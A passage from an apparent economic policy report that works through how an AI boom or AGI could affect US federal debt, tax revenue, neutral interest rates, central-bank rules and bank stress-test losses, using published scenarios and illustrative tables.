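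The July paper by Dynan and colleagues is the best case to study because it includes enough of its calculations for readers to trace each part of the result to a rule.

### Four scenarios and one debt ratio

Dynan and colleagues start from CBO's long-term projection, in which federal debt reaches 175 per cent of GDP after thirty years, and create four versions that add AI. All four assume that Congress makes no policy changes.

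| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | +16% | 136 (39 lower) |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, as wages and profits | +16% | 126 (49 lower) |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth, as wages and profits | +16% | 126 (49 lower) |
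| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Richest fifth, as profits only | +35% | 126 (49 lower) |

Debt still rises from today's 101 per cent of GDP in all four scenarios. The last three rows have the same debt figure, but for different reasons. Dynan and colleagues didn't make a separate estimate for the job-loss scenario. They assumed that the people still in work make up for the missing labour, perhaps by working longer hours, so GDP and the split between wages and profits are the same as in the unequal-growth scenario, and therefore so is debt. In the capital-wins scenario, two large effects happen to cancel each other out.

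### Where the 39 points come from

Faster growth affects the debt ratio through four channels. It raises tax revenue, raises spending by less than it raises GDP, shrinks existing debt relative to the economy, and pushes up the interest rate on new borrowing.

The revenue channel contributes only 2 of the 39 points in the shared-growth scenario. Revenue rises a great deal in dollars, but most of the increase just keeps pace with the larger economy. After three decades, revenue is only 0.14 percentage points higher relative to GDP, because people move into higher tax brackets. Spending that lags behind GDP contributes 30 points, and the existing debt and higher interest rates together contribute the other 7.

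That lag has several causes. Social Security sets a new retiree's first payment in line with wages but then raises it only with prices. Someone who retires ten years into the boom therefore benefits from wage growth in those ten years but not from any afterwards. When CBO tests faster growth, it leaves spending on Medicare, the health programme for older people, unchanged for the first ten years. Spending on Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, lags a little more because fewer people are poor enough to qualify.

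Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which includes defence, rises only with inflation for the first decade. Under CBO's method, it would shrink from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.0 per cent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues already assumed more spending than CBO, because they let it grow in line with GDP after the first decade and a transition, which leaves it at 4.5 per cent.

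They call the improvement "at least partly illusory", and the historical record supports them. Non-defence discretionary spending, like revenue, has shown no trend as a share of GDP for sixty years, and defence spending has shown none for thirty. If Congress kept all non-interest spending at the share of GDP that CBO projects, the 30-point improvement would disappear and debt would reach about 166 per cent of GDP instead of 136.

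Congress probably wouldn't go that far, since price-indexing of pensions is settled law and has already lasted through plenty of economic growth. "Partly" is therefore the right word. But Dynan and colleagues also point out that median US income, after inflation, is more than 50 per cent higher than it was half a century ago, and that voters are no more willing to accept higher taxes or lower benefits.

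### Why twice the boom brings no more relief

In the unequal-growth scenario, the higher average tax rate on the richest fifth reduces debt by another 10 percentage points of GDP. The productivity gain is twice as large in the capital-wins scenario, and the debt reduction would nearly double too if the extra income were shared between wages and profits. Debt would then be 94 points lower than in CBO's projection, at about 81 per cent of GDP, which is below its current level.

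The difference between 94 and 49 comes from a single tax rate. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government collects about 15 per cent of the extra capital income, compared with the 25.9 per cent it collects on average from the richest fifth. They built the 15 per cent in three steps:

- New investment that only just pays for itself faces a rate of about 6 per cent on equipment and 21 per cent on buildings, or roughly 10 per cent overall.
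- Profits beyond that, and returns on existing assets, face the 21 per cent corporate tax and then an effective 9 per cent on capital gains. Together these take 28 per cent, since 1 − (0.79 × 0.91) = 0.28.
- Half the income at each rate gives 19 per cent, which they cut to 15 to allow for tax evasion.

After thirty years GDP is 35 per cent higher, so the extra output makes up 26 per cent of the economy (35/135). Taxing that output at 15 per cent instead of 25.9 per cent loses revenue worth 2.8 per cent of GDP in that year. The annual loss starts near zero and grows. By this calculation, it adds up to about 42 per cent of GDP over the three decades before interest, close to the published gap of 45 per cent.

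So each percentage point on the capital tax rate reduces debt by roughly 4 points. Without the allowance for evasion, the reduction would be about 65 points instead of 49. If the whole gain took the form of ordinary returns on new investment, taxed at 10 per cent, the reduction would be under 30 points. The second case seems more likely in the early years of an AI boom, because servers count as equipment. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, adds that businesses may reduce their taxable income in the short term by deducting what they spend on AI.

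The 49 points also leave out support for the people who lost their jobs. Six per cent of the American labour force is about 10 million people. The Budget Lab at Yale, a centre that models federal policy, has tried two levels of support for displaced workers. Fortune (2026) reports these as $5,500 each, about what the country spends per unemployed worker, and $42,400 each, about what it spends per retiree. Supporting 10 million people would therefore cost $55 billion or $424 billion a year. The higher figure is about 1.3 per cent of today's GDP. If the job losses built up steadily over thirty years and support rose with GDP, the higher level of support would use up about 20 of the 49 points.

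These scenarios also assume that the missing workers' output is replaced at no cost. Without that replacement, a 2 per cent fall in employment would lower GDP by about 1.2 per cent at a labour share of 60 per cent, and the government would lose revenue worth a quarter of a per cent of GDP every year. In *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, their summary for a general audience, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner say that job losses "might not have any automatic effect" on the budget beyond those of growth and distribution. That follows from the assumption of costless replacement, which a tail case should drop.

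### Longer lives, fewer workers and more defence

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), a working paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compares four scenarios over ten years: a conventional productivity boom, one that disrupts the labour market, one that improves health, and one that does all of these at once. A once-in-a-generation boom could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 per cent of GDP to 2 per cent, but five side effects could then cancel more than half of that reduction.

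Two of the five, lower tax revenue from capital and higher interest rates, are also in Dynan and colleagues' paper. The other three are new. If AI improves medicine, more people live to draw pensions and use Medicare. If AI discourages people from working, they stop paying payroll tax and some claim food or disability benefits. And if rival countries build AI weapons, the United States may feel it has to spend to keep up.

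Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports that by 2036 there could be 3 million more people of retirement age and 6 million fewer people working. Debt service could cost an extra $60 billion, and defence an extra $350 billion over the decade. Without these side effects, the boom would reduce the 2036 deficit by $2.2 trillion, so they would have to add more than $1.1 trillion to the deficit to cancel more than half of that reduction.

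Defence and debt service account for little of the offset. Three million retirees at $42,400 each would add about $127 billion a year, which is more than either but still a small part. Most of the offset therefore seems to come from the labour market, as people leave work and income moves from wages to profits. This suggests that a budget office with limited time could model those two effects carefully and cover an arms race only briefly.

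It is also hardest to tell whether the health effect would raise or lower the deficit. In an earlier paper, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) considered only AI's possible effects on death rates and on the price and use of health care. Depending on how these effects combine, the annual deficit in 2044 could be 1.63 per cent of GDP higher or 0.82 per cent of GDP lower. A technology can improve people's health while worsening the budget, and a modeller who includes AI in a projection only as a change in productivity will miss this.

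The Yale researchers got a similar result from different inputs, the productivity forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Gaudette and Moller report that the forecast productivity gains would reduce the deficit by 1.6 per cent of GDP by 2035, or by 0.8 per cent with fewer people in the labour force and some spending on displaced workers. Side effects cancel about half of the gain in both teams' estimates, although the size of the gain differs a lot. Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate matters far more than any other variable, so a ministry that has to choose should widen the range of growth rates it considers before refining its estimates of side effects.

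### Illustration: a third more GDP, a smaller share in tax

The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues is a good test of the revenue rule because GDP rises by 32.4 per cent while the labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It applies tax rates of 25.9 per cent to labour income and 15 per cent to capital income, both from Dynan and colleagues, and sets GDP without AI at 100.

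| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132.4 |
| Labour income | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| Capital income | 40.0 | 72.6 |
| Tax on labour at 25.9% | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Tax on capital at 15% | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Total revenue | 21.5 | 26.4 |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 21.5% | 19.9% |

Revenue rises by a little over a fifth, all of it from capital, but falls by 1.6 percentage points relative to GDP. With $\tau_L$ and $\tau_K$ for the two tax rates and $s_L$ for the labour share, the rule is

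$$\frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \tau_K + (\tau_L - \tau_K)\,s_L$$

so what matters is the gap between the rates. The 25.9 per cent is really the average rate on all the income of the richest fifth, which makes it too high for ordinary wages and explains why revenue starts at 21.5 per cent of GDP here when the actual federal figure is 17.5. With 20.6 per cent on labour, the average for all households, revenue would fall by only 0.8 points of GDP. At the OBR's effective rates for Britain, the same shift would cost 2.8 points.

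Whether the budget improves depends on spending. Suppose the budget, excluding interest, balances at the start. If spending stays at 21.5 in absolute terms, the government ends up with a surplus of 3.7 per cent of the new GDP, but if spending grows in line with GDP, it runs a deficit of 1.6 per cent. The extra revenue would cover roughly two-fifths of the transfer needed to restore office workers' income.

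The case in a footnote by Korinek and colleagues is worse for the budget, because GDP rises only a little while labour income falls. At the same tax rates, revenue rises by less than 3 per cent, enough to replace about a seventh of what workers lost. The revenue gain comes only from the extra output, but the loss from a falling labour share applies to the entire economy, so a modest boom with a large shift to capital can leave the government with hardly any extra revenue.

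*How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026), a study from the Budget Lab at Yale, estimates that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 per cent, by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if the labour and capital shares of income stayed at their current levels.

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell dramatically and for many years. The table shows that this is roughly right, since even a fall of 15 points leaves revenue higher than before if GDP grows by more than about 8 per cent. The paper considers a fall that large and long highly unlikely because displaced workers rarely leave the labour market for good. This argument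 is weaker, since falling wages can reduce the labour share even when everybody has a job, and in Korinek and Suh's model they make it collapse.

Rapid growth also reduces existing debt as a share of GDP, an effect this table leaves out. A debt of 100 per cent of GDP becomes 76 per cent if GDP is suddenly about a third larger. That one-off gain of 24 points would offset a revenue loss of 1.6 points a year for about fifteen years. The gain depends on growth coming before higher interest rates.

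### Illustration: interest first, growth later

Interest rates could rise years before growth does, because investors act on what they expect. Suppose a government has debt of 100 per cent of GDP and pays 3.5 per cent on all of it. GDP grows by 4 per cent a year, including inflation, and the primary deficit is always 2 per cent of GDP. At the start of year 1, the market rate jumps to 5.5 per cent because investors expect an AI boom, but growth stays at 4 per cent for five years. These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any country.

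The higher rate affects the government's interest bill gradually. Here a fifth of the original debt falls due each year, and only that part and new borrowing move to 5.5 per cent.

| Year | Average interest rate | Debt ratio | Debt ratio if rates had not risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 101.9 | 101.5 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 104.3 | 103.0 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 107.1 | 104.5 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 110.3 | 106.0 |
| 5 | 5.5% | 113.8 | 107.5 |

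In the first year, the ratio of debt to GDP is less than half a percentage point higher, a difference a debt office could easily miss. By the fifth year, it is 6 points higher, and interest payments are 5.8 per cent of GDP instead of 3.6. A government that had borrowed at longer maturities would be in a better position. If only a tenth of the old debt fell due each year, the ratio would reach 111.2 per cent in year 5, compared with 117.7 per cent if all of it fell due immediately.

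If the boom arrives in year 6 and raises growth by 2 points, to 6 per cent, the increase only matches the earlier rise in interest rates. The gap between the two rates returns to its starting level, and almost all the extra debt remains. If growth rises by 3 points instead, the debt ratio returns in year 11 to the path it would have followed without AI, provided the government spends nothing extra on the transition in the meantime.

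A standard sensitivity analysis misses this problem because it usually raises growth and interest rates in the same year. That may well be a good guide to the long run, but the order in which the two rise can cost several per cent of GDP. A stress test ought to include at least one version in which interest rates rise before growth does.

### Taxing an economy without wages

So far wages have remained the largest source of tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what a government could tax if they no longer were. They begin with the most that any tax on labour could raise. As the rate goes up, people work less, so there is a rate beyond which revenue falls. At that peak, revenue as a share of GDP is

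$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y} = \frac{s_L}{1 + e\,s_L}$$

where $s_L$ is the labour share and $e$ measures how strongly people respond to their take-home pay. With $e$ at 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the ceiling is 46 per cent of GDP when the labour share is 60 per cent, 37 per cent when it is 45, and 18 per cent when it is 20. Once the labour share dropped below about 19 per cent, no tax on wages could raise what the US federal government collects now, even at rates above 90 per cent.

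By this measure, the extreme scenario for 2030 is far from the limit. The federal government could in principle make up the lost revenue by taxing wages more heavily, although few people would want it to raise taxes on wage earners when their income had stopped growing. The limit becomes a constraint only as the economy approaches AGI.

Korinek and Lockwood would then rely on taxing consumption. A constant tax on spending is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on the wealth people already own. When wages disappear, only the tax on wealth is left, and the owners of capital pay it whenever they spend. A constant consumption tax doesn't reduce the reward for investing, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or in ten years, whereas a tax on capital income penalises people who wait to spend.

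They estimate that collecting all current American tax revenue (federal, state and local, about a quarter of GDP) from consumption alone would require a tax of about 37.5 per cent on pre-tax prices. Some European countries already charge value-added tax at 25 per cent or more, so this rate is high but not absurd. The United States, however, has no federal value-added tax.

In practice, people respond to high sales taxes by evading them or by doing more for themselves at home, where their work is untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood accept that if this limits how high a consumption tax can go, some tax on ordinary capital income becomes worthwhile, and they note that other prominent economists would tax capital income anyway. They also favour heavier taxes on rents, such as the excess returns from land or a monopoly, because taxing rents does not discourage economic activity. But it is hard to distinguish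 a rent from the reward for a risky bet that paid off, and AI companies will have plenty of both.

A budget office should worry more about timing. The rich save a large part of their income, and a consumption tax collects nothing on those savings until they spend them. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, consumption would shrink for several years unless foreigners financed most of the investment. In those same years, wages would be failing as a tax base and displaced workers would need support. Tax theory favors a consumption tax in the long run, but relying on one could make the transition harder to pay for.

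At a later stage, even taxing consumption might not raise enough revenue. Korinek and Lockwood consider autonomous AGI systems that produce most of the output and reinvest much of it in their own expansion, so people never buy that share. They treat taxing these systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. In their simplest version, the best annual tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. If that capital were worth 3.5 times annual GDP, as all capital is in Korinek and colleagues' model, the tax would raise 14 per cent of GDP.

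No finance ministry needs to plan for that yet, and the 4 per cent comes from a very stylised model. But the idea can already help ministries decide when to tax computing power or robots. Such taxes make more sense once machines use most of what they produce than while people are still the main consumers. A ministry could therefore reject a compute tax for the 2020s without ruling it out for good.

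### What a true tail case would add

The capital-wins scenario is the most severe of Dynan and colleagues' four, but it is still far milder than AGI. Ninety-four per cent of the workforce remains, GDP ends up 35 per cent higher, and the labour share falls to about 44 per cent if it starts at 60. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which is also well short of AGI, reaches nearly the same outcome in three and a half years instead of thirty. Congress could amend the tax code several times in thirty years, but might do so only once in three and a half.

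A true tail case would need income support on a scale that no existing programme was designed for. American unemployment insurance typically pays about half of a person's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, which would do little for someone whose occupation no longer exists. Many people would also lose their health insurance, because they get it through their employer. The trust funds behind Social Security and Medicare depend on payroll taxes, and Bove reports that they are already due to run out in 2032 and 2033.

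The usual alternative is a universal basic income. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. A payment of $3,000 would cost over $1 trillion. According to the magazine Reason (2026), an extra percentage point of productivity growth every year would bring in $834 billion a year by 2036, so even the smaller payment would cost more than all the extra revenue from a strong but ordinary boom. AGI might double GDP or more, which would make $15,000 each much easier to afford, but the years after the jobs have gone and before GDP has doubled would be difficult.

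Profits are also easier to move than workers. In the first illustration, the government taxes all the extra capital income. If companies booked half of it abroad, revenue would rise by 11 per cent instead of 22. Raising the tax rate on what remained would encourage them to move more. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide tax whose rate rises with a company's profits, built on the OECD's existing agreement on a minimum corporate tax. This would help if governments adopted it, but the countries where the AI companies are based would have the least reason to, so a cautious ministry should leave it out of its tail case.

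Barhoumi and colleagues warn that countries that buy AI without producing it would be in the worst position. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost 100 with an AI service that costs 60. At the tax rates used above, the government loses 25.9 in tax on wages. If the AI company is domestic, the 40 the firm saves and the 60 the AI company receives are both taxable at home, and at 15 per cent they bring in 15. If the AI company is foreign, only the 40 is taxable, and it brings in 6. The importing country therefore loses about 20 for every 100 of wages, nearly twice as much as the producing country. It could recover some of that by taxing the AI services that households buy, which Korinek and Lockwood think existing value-added taxes could handle. That wouldn't reach most of the services that replace workers, because businesses generally reclaim value-added tax on what they buy.

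Such a country would still have to borrow at world interest rates. In the second illustration, the boom eventually arrived and helped to cover the higher interest the government had paid while waiting for it. If the boom happens only elsewhere, the country's growth stays at 4 per cent while its government still pays 5.5 per cent interest. After ten years its debt reaches about 133 per cent of GDP, compared with 115 per cent if AI had never changed interest rates. Many poorer countries would also start with less room to borrow, and Barhoumi and colleagues expect some of them to lose investment as robots make it cheaper to manufacture in rich countries. For a finance ministry in one of these countries, the most useful tail case may be one in which AI transforms other economies but not its own.

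## Interest rates, inflation and bank losses in central-bank scenarios

A finance ministry can take its interest-rate path from another forecaster, but a central bank has to set the rate that path depends on. To set it during an AI transition, the bank would need a scenario that includes the neutral interest rate, the path of inflation, what a given level of unemployment means, and the losses banks and investors would suffer. The model by Korinek and colleagues covers only output, wages and unemployment, so central-bank staff would have to work out most of this themselves.

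### Two forces on the neutral rate

In his June talk at the Bank of England, Korinek described two opposing forces on r*. Firms compete for savings to fund more data centres and machines, which raises r*, while workers who fear for their jobs save more, which lowers it.

Fear of job loss can have a large effect. Suppose a worker expects to spend 2 per cent more next year than this year, and cares slightly less about next year than about this one. On standard assumptions, she would neither save nor borrow at a real interest rate of about 3 per cent. Now give her a 5 per cent chance of losing her job and having to live on 60 per cent of what she spends today. The rate at which she neither saves nor borrows becomes

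$$r = \frac{1}{0.99 \times \left(\dfrac{0.95}{1.02} + \dfrac{0.05}{0.60}\right)} - 1 \approx -0.5\%$$

The 0.99 is the weight she puts on next year, and the bracket averages the value of an extra pound across the two outcomes. The one-in-twenty risk lowers her rate by about 3.5 percentage points, roughly two from her lower expected income and the rest from precaution.

However, the market rate depends on all savers, and those with the most wealth affect it most. Korinek is describing workers who spend most of any extra income, and he adds that the effect depends on household balance sheets. People with few savings have the strongest reason to build a reserve but the least money to set aside. Generous unemployment insurance would also weaken the motive to save, so r* would depend partly on the finance ministry's decisions.

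Investment looks likely to rise more than saving if AI spreads quickly. If every worker saved an extra tenth of their pay, saving would rise by about 6 per cent of GDP. The substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues requires extra investment of about 14 per cent of GDP a year, so r* would rise if investment on that scale happened. In a milder scenario, r* could rise or fall. It might also rise for a few years and then fall, because layoffs may continue after the data centres are finished.

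### When machines build machines

Korinek also gave a limiting case. Once machines can build and run more machines without human labour, the neutral rate settles at

$$r^* = A - \delta$$

$A$ is what a unit of machinery produces in a year, counted in units of machinery, and $\delta$ is the share that wears out. Someone who owns 100 machines therefore has $100 \times (1 + A - \delta)$ a year later, a return of $A - \delta$. Nobody would lend money for less than that, and no borrower could afford to pay more. Korinek and Suh's model sets $A$ to 0.5 and $\delta$ to 0.10, so the neutral rate would be 40 per cent a year after inflation.

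In this limit, people who save more out of fear no longer lower the interest rate. Normally, extra saving funds less and less profitable projects, so returns fall. Here each additional machine earns as much as the last, so extra saving only makes the machine economy grow faster.

A central bank that targets consumer prices still couldn't set its rate by this formula. Korinek expects machine-made goods to keep getting cheaper, while work that still needs people becomes the bottleneck. If machines lost 20 per cent of their value each year relative to what households buy, an owner whose stock of machines grew by 40 per cent in a year would be only 12 per cent richer (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). If machines lost 30 per cent, the owner would be 2 per cent poorer. A modeller therefore needs a path for relative prices as well as $A$ and $\delta$, and small differences in that path could move the interest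 rate from very high to negative.

### Do bond markets expect AGI?

If interest rates would be much higher after AGI, investors who expected AGI should already demand more for lending over thirty years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to two outcomes. If AI is going to make people much richer, they have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow against their future income. If AI might kill everyone, saving is also less attractive, because savers may not live to spend the money. A simple version of the standard formula contains both effects:

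$$r \approx \rho + p + \eta g$$

Here $\rho$ is people's impatience, $p$ is the yearly probability of catastrophe, $g$ is the growth of consumption, and $\eta$ is how quickly the value people place on an extra pound falls as they get richer. A rise in either $p$ or $g$ raises the real interest rate $r$.

The economists Halperin, Mazlish and Chow first made the argument in *AGI and the EMH* in January 2023. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. Real interest rates at 30- to 50-year maturities were low at the time, and the economists thought this meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within that period or that markets were badly underestimating it.

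The argument is stronger against confident predictions of AGI than against a tail risk. As an illustration, suppose $\rho$ is 1 per cent, $\eta$ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, so the real rate is 3 per cent. Suppose also that AI may permanently raise growth to 10 per cent in ten years' time.

| Probability of the boom | 30-year real interest rate today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 14% | 3.4% |
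| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

The rate rises slowly because a bond's price is an average over possible futures. A promise of £1 in thirty years is worth 41p today if the boom never comes and 8p if it certainly does. With a 14 per cent chance of the boom, it is still worth 36p. A 14 per cent chance of extinction after ten years, with no boom, would raise the 30-year rate by only half a percentage point.

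Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 per cent chance. Even if they had all expected such progress to lead to 10 per cent growth, which they did not, investors who agreed with them would have moved long-term rates by less than an ordinary bad year for inflation might. Low real rates are therefore a poor reason for a central bank to leave AGI out of its scenarios.

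Long-term borrowing costs have risen since the spring, when Barhoumi and colleagues saw little sign of AGI in real rates. Government bond yields in several advanced economies are near two-decade highs, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. But these yields include expected inflation, and the Bank attributes the British rise mainly to higher expected policy rates, which it links to energy prices and resilient growth. In France, fiscal and political worries mattered more. The Bank thinks AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world because companies are competing for capital now, which would happen even if investors expected AI to become only a profitable new industry.

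*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects to the theory itself, arguing that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth means more of the same cars and holidays, an extra pound will matter less to people when they are rich. If it means treatments that nobody can buy today, people might want to save as much as they can for them, which would lower interest rates.

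The formula also treats the population as one average person. An investor might expect AI to double GDP and still buy bonds because she expects to lose her job. Low rates could then reflect fear about AI rather than indifference to it. The extinction half of the argument depends on people behaving recklessly when they expect disaster. Many would probably keep saving in case they were wrong, since that is the only case in which their savings matter.

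Competition for wealth could push the other way. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of AI labour will depend on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and even moderate versions of the assumption raise interest rates considerably. In the main case, one-year rates reach 10 to 16 per cent, against about 3 per cent without the competition. Households also accept lower returns on productive capital, because owning it helps them secure a larger share of AI labour. If that happened, a central bank that estimated r* from the profits firms earn on their machines would greatly underestimate it.

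Interest rates are nowhere near 10 per cent today, so either few households expect transformative AI soon or they don't think about it in this way. For planning, it seems safer to run each scenario with at least two paths for r* than to choose one based on the bond market. The high path also matters to the finance ministry, because interest rates that rise before growth picks up add to government debt.

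### The same data, two interest rates

A 2 per cent inflation target applies to the average of all prices, and AI could make individual prices diverge widely. Suppose goods and services that machines produce make up half of household spending, and their prices fall by 10 per cent a year. To keep average inflation at 2 per cent, prices in the other half would have to rise by 14 per cent a year. A committee used to treating haircut prices and care-home fees as a sign of underlying inflation would want to raise rates, which would be a mistake by its own target because average inflation would already be 2 per cent.

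Barhoumi and colleagues make the general point that large changes in relative prices make inflation harder to diagnose. The order of events makes it harder still, because a technology that eventually lowers prices could first raise electricity bills. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) warned that AI investment could be inflationary in the short term if data centres strained the electricity supply. In the longer run, he expected higher productivity to let wages and activity grow faster without adding to inflation.

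Unemployment would be an even less reliable guide, because people without jobs might no longer represent spare capacity. Economists use $u^*$ for the natural rate of unemployment, the lowest rate an economy can sustain without inflation becoming a problem. A common version of the Taylor rule, a formula that many central banks consult when they set rates, is

$$i = r^* + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + (u^* - u)$$

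where $i$ is the policy rate, $\pi$ inflation and $u$ unemployment. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, American unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent. Assume that inflation is 2 per cent. If the central bank keeps an old estimate of 1 per cent for r* and 3.8 per cent for $u^*$, the rule gives

$$i = 1 + 2 + 0 + (3.8 - 11.9) = -5.1\%$$

In that case, the central bank should cut rates as far as it can and then look for other ways to stimulate the economy. If AI has instead raised r* to 4 per cent, a value chosen for illustration, and nearly all the new unemployment is structural, $u^*$ is close to 11.9 per cent and the rule gives a rate of 6 per cent. That is 11 percentage points higher than in the first case, although inflation and unemployment are the same in both.

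In that model, weak spending causes none of the unemployment, so the higher rate is closer to correct. In a real transition, weak spending would probably cause some of it. If it caused half of the extra unemployment, the rule would give a rate of about 2 per cent. Barr acknowledged that policymakers might find it hard to tell structural from cyclical changes as they happen, and that some parts of the labour market might be changing structurally while others were not.

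Korinek considers monetary policy a blunt instrument when spending collapses among one group of workers, since a rate cut reaches everyone. He would rather governments support those workers directly, leaving the central bank free to focus on the whole economy. This is good advice if the government acts, but a central-bank scenario should also cover the case where it doesn't, because the central bank would then come under strong pressure to cut rates for a problem that lower rates can't solve.

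### What Michael Barr's scenarios concluded

Barr has used AI scenarios in at least four speeches since February 2025. The scenarios reflect his own views, not the Federal Reserve's projections. He has not assigned them probabilities or developed them into paths that a modeller could use.

Barr first described two scenarios, an incremental future and a transformative one, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2025). He was then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, and his advice was mainly for banks and their regulators. In May 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Barr, 2025) applied the same two scenarios to jobs. He still had two that November, according to GMT8 Press' *Fed governor Barr believes that AI will change the economy* (2025), but he had three by February 2026.

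| Speech | Scenarios | Where disappointing AI fits in | Main conclusions for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Incremental; transformative | Part of the incremental scenario, with a possible fall in share prices | Understand the technology, govern it well, watch for herding in markets |
| May 2025 | The same two, for jobs | Part of the incremental scenario, as a plateau in progress | Reassess $u^*$ and r* |
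| February 2026 | Gradual adoption; "jobless boom"; stall | A separate scenario, in which the main risk moves to finance | AI boom unlikely to be a reason to cut rates |

Barr's transformative scenario became much more pessimistic over the year. In the first speech, he illustrated it with fusion energy, self-healing materials and cures for incurable diseases, and said only that some workers' jobs might disappear. In the February 2026 version, layoffs soar and a large share of the population is "essentially unemployable".

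The more useful change was adding a separate scenario in which AI disappoints, because it points supervisors to particular borrowers. In 2025, a plateau in AI progress was compatible with a fairly comfortable future. In 2026, Barr described what might cause a stall, such as a shortage of training data, electricity or capital, and compared the possible results with the American railway failures of the 1890s and the telecoms bust of the early 2000s.

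His conclusions about interest rates are less complete. In May 2025, he said that a permanent rise in productivity growth, which could occur in either scenario, tends to raise $r^*$. He also thought $u^*$ could rise if people needed a long time to retrain, or fall if the workforce shifted towards groups with low unemployment, such as graduates. A fall looks less likely if AI mainly replaces office workers. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, cognitive workers have the higher unemployment rate.

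By February 2026, Barr had modestly raised his estimate of r*. He argued that AI would increase investment and that households expecting higher wages would save less, so an AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lower rates. His conclusion is best read as applying to gradual adoption, the scenario he thought the research supported most. In a jobless boom, many households would expect lower wages and save more. In a stall, investment would fall sharply, and the central bank would probably want to cut rates.

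Other evidence from that month supports his view of the present. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* describes a survey of 6,000 business managers in four countries, more than 90 per cent of whom said AI had not affected employment at their firms. Firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years and to reduce employment by almost 1 per cent. A scenario exercise becomes useful when a central bank's staff work out a separate interest-rate path for each of the three futures, since the bank doesn't need the exercise to prepare for its most likely case.

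### From a story to a loss

A stress test of banks begins with a story and ends with an amount of money. Staff first turn the story into yearly paths for GDP, unemployment, share prices, house prices and interest rates. They then estimate how many borrowers of each kind would default, and how much a bank would recover from those who did. For each group of loans, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{amount lent} \times \text{share that defaults} \times \text{share not recovered}$$

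Finally, they subtract the losses from the bank's earnings and capital and check whether enough capital remains.

AI could cause large losses in two ways. Investors could lose faith in AI and stop paying for data centres, or AI could succeed and displace workers who have loans to repay. The table applies both scenarios to a hypothetical bank with £100 billion of loans. In the crash scenario, share prices halve, unemployment reaches 7 per cent and the central bank cuts interest rates. In the displacement scenario, unemployment reaches 12 per cent, share prices rise overall and interest rates stay high. The default and loss rates are illustrative guesses, since no past episode provides them.

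| Type of loan | Amount, £bn | Crash: default rate / share lost | Crash: loss, £bn | Displacement: default rate / share lost | Displacement: loss, £bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 60 | 2% / 15% | 0.2 | 8% / 30% | 1.4 |
| Credit cards and personal loans | 10 | 8% / 80% | 0.6 | 20% / 80% | 1.6 |
| Ordinary business loans | 25 | 6% / 40% | 0.6 | 8% / 40% | 0.8 |
| Data centres and AI suppliers | 5 | 40% / 60% | 1.2 | 2% / 60% | 0.1 |
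| Total | 100 | | 2.6 | | 3.9 |

Almost half of the losses in the crash scenario come from the 5 per cent of loans that financed AI. In the displacement scenario, more than three-quarters come from households, and the AI loans are among the bank's safest. A bank with £20 billion in AI loans and £45 billion in mortgages would lose £6.2 billion in the crash and £3.7 billion in the displacement scenario. If it could absorb losses of up to £5 billion, it would fail the crash test but pass the displacement test. It would also pass a single test that averaged the two scenarios, which would put its losses at about £4.9 billion.

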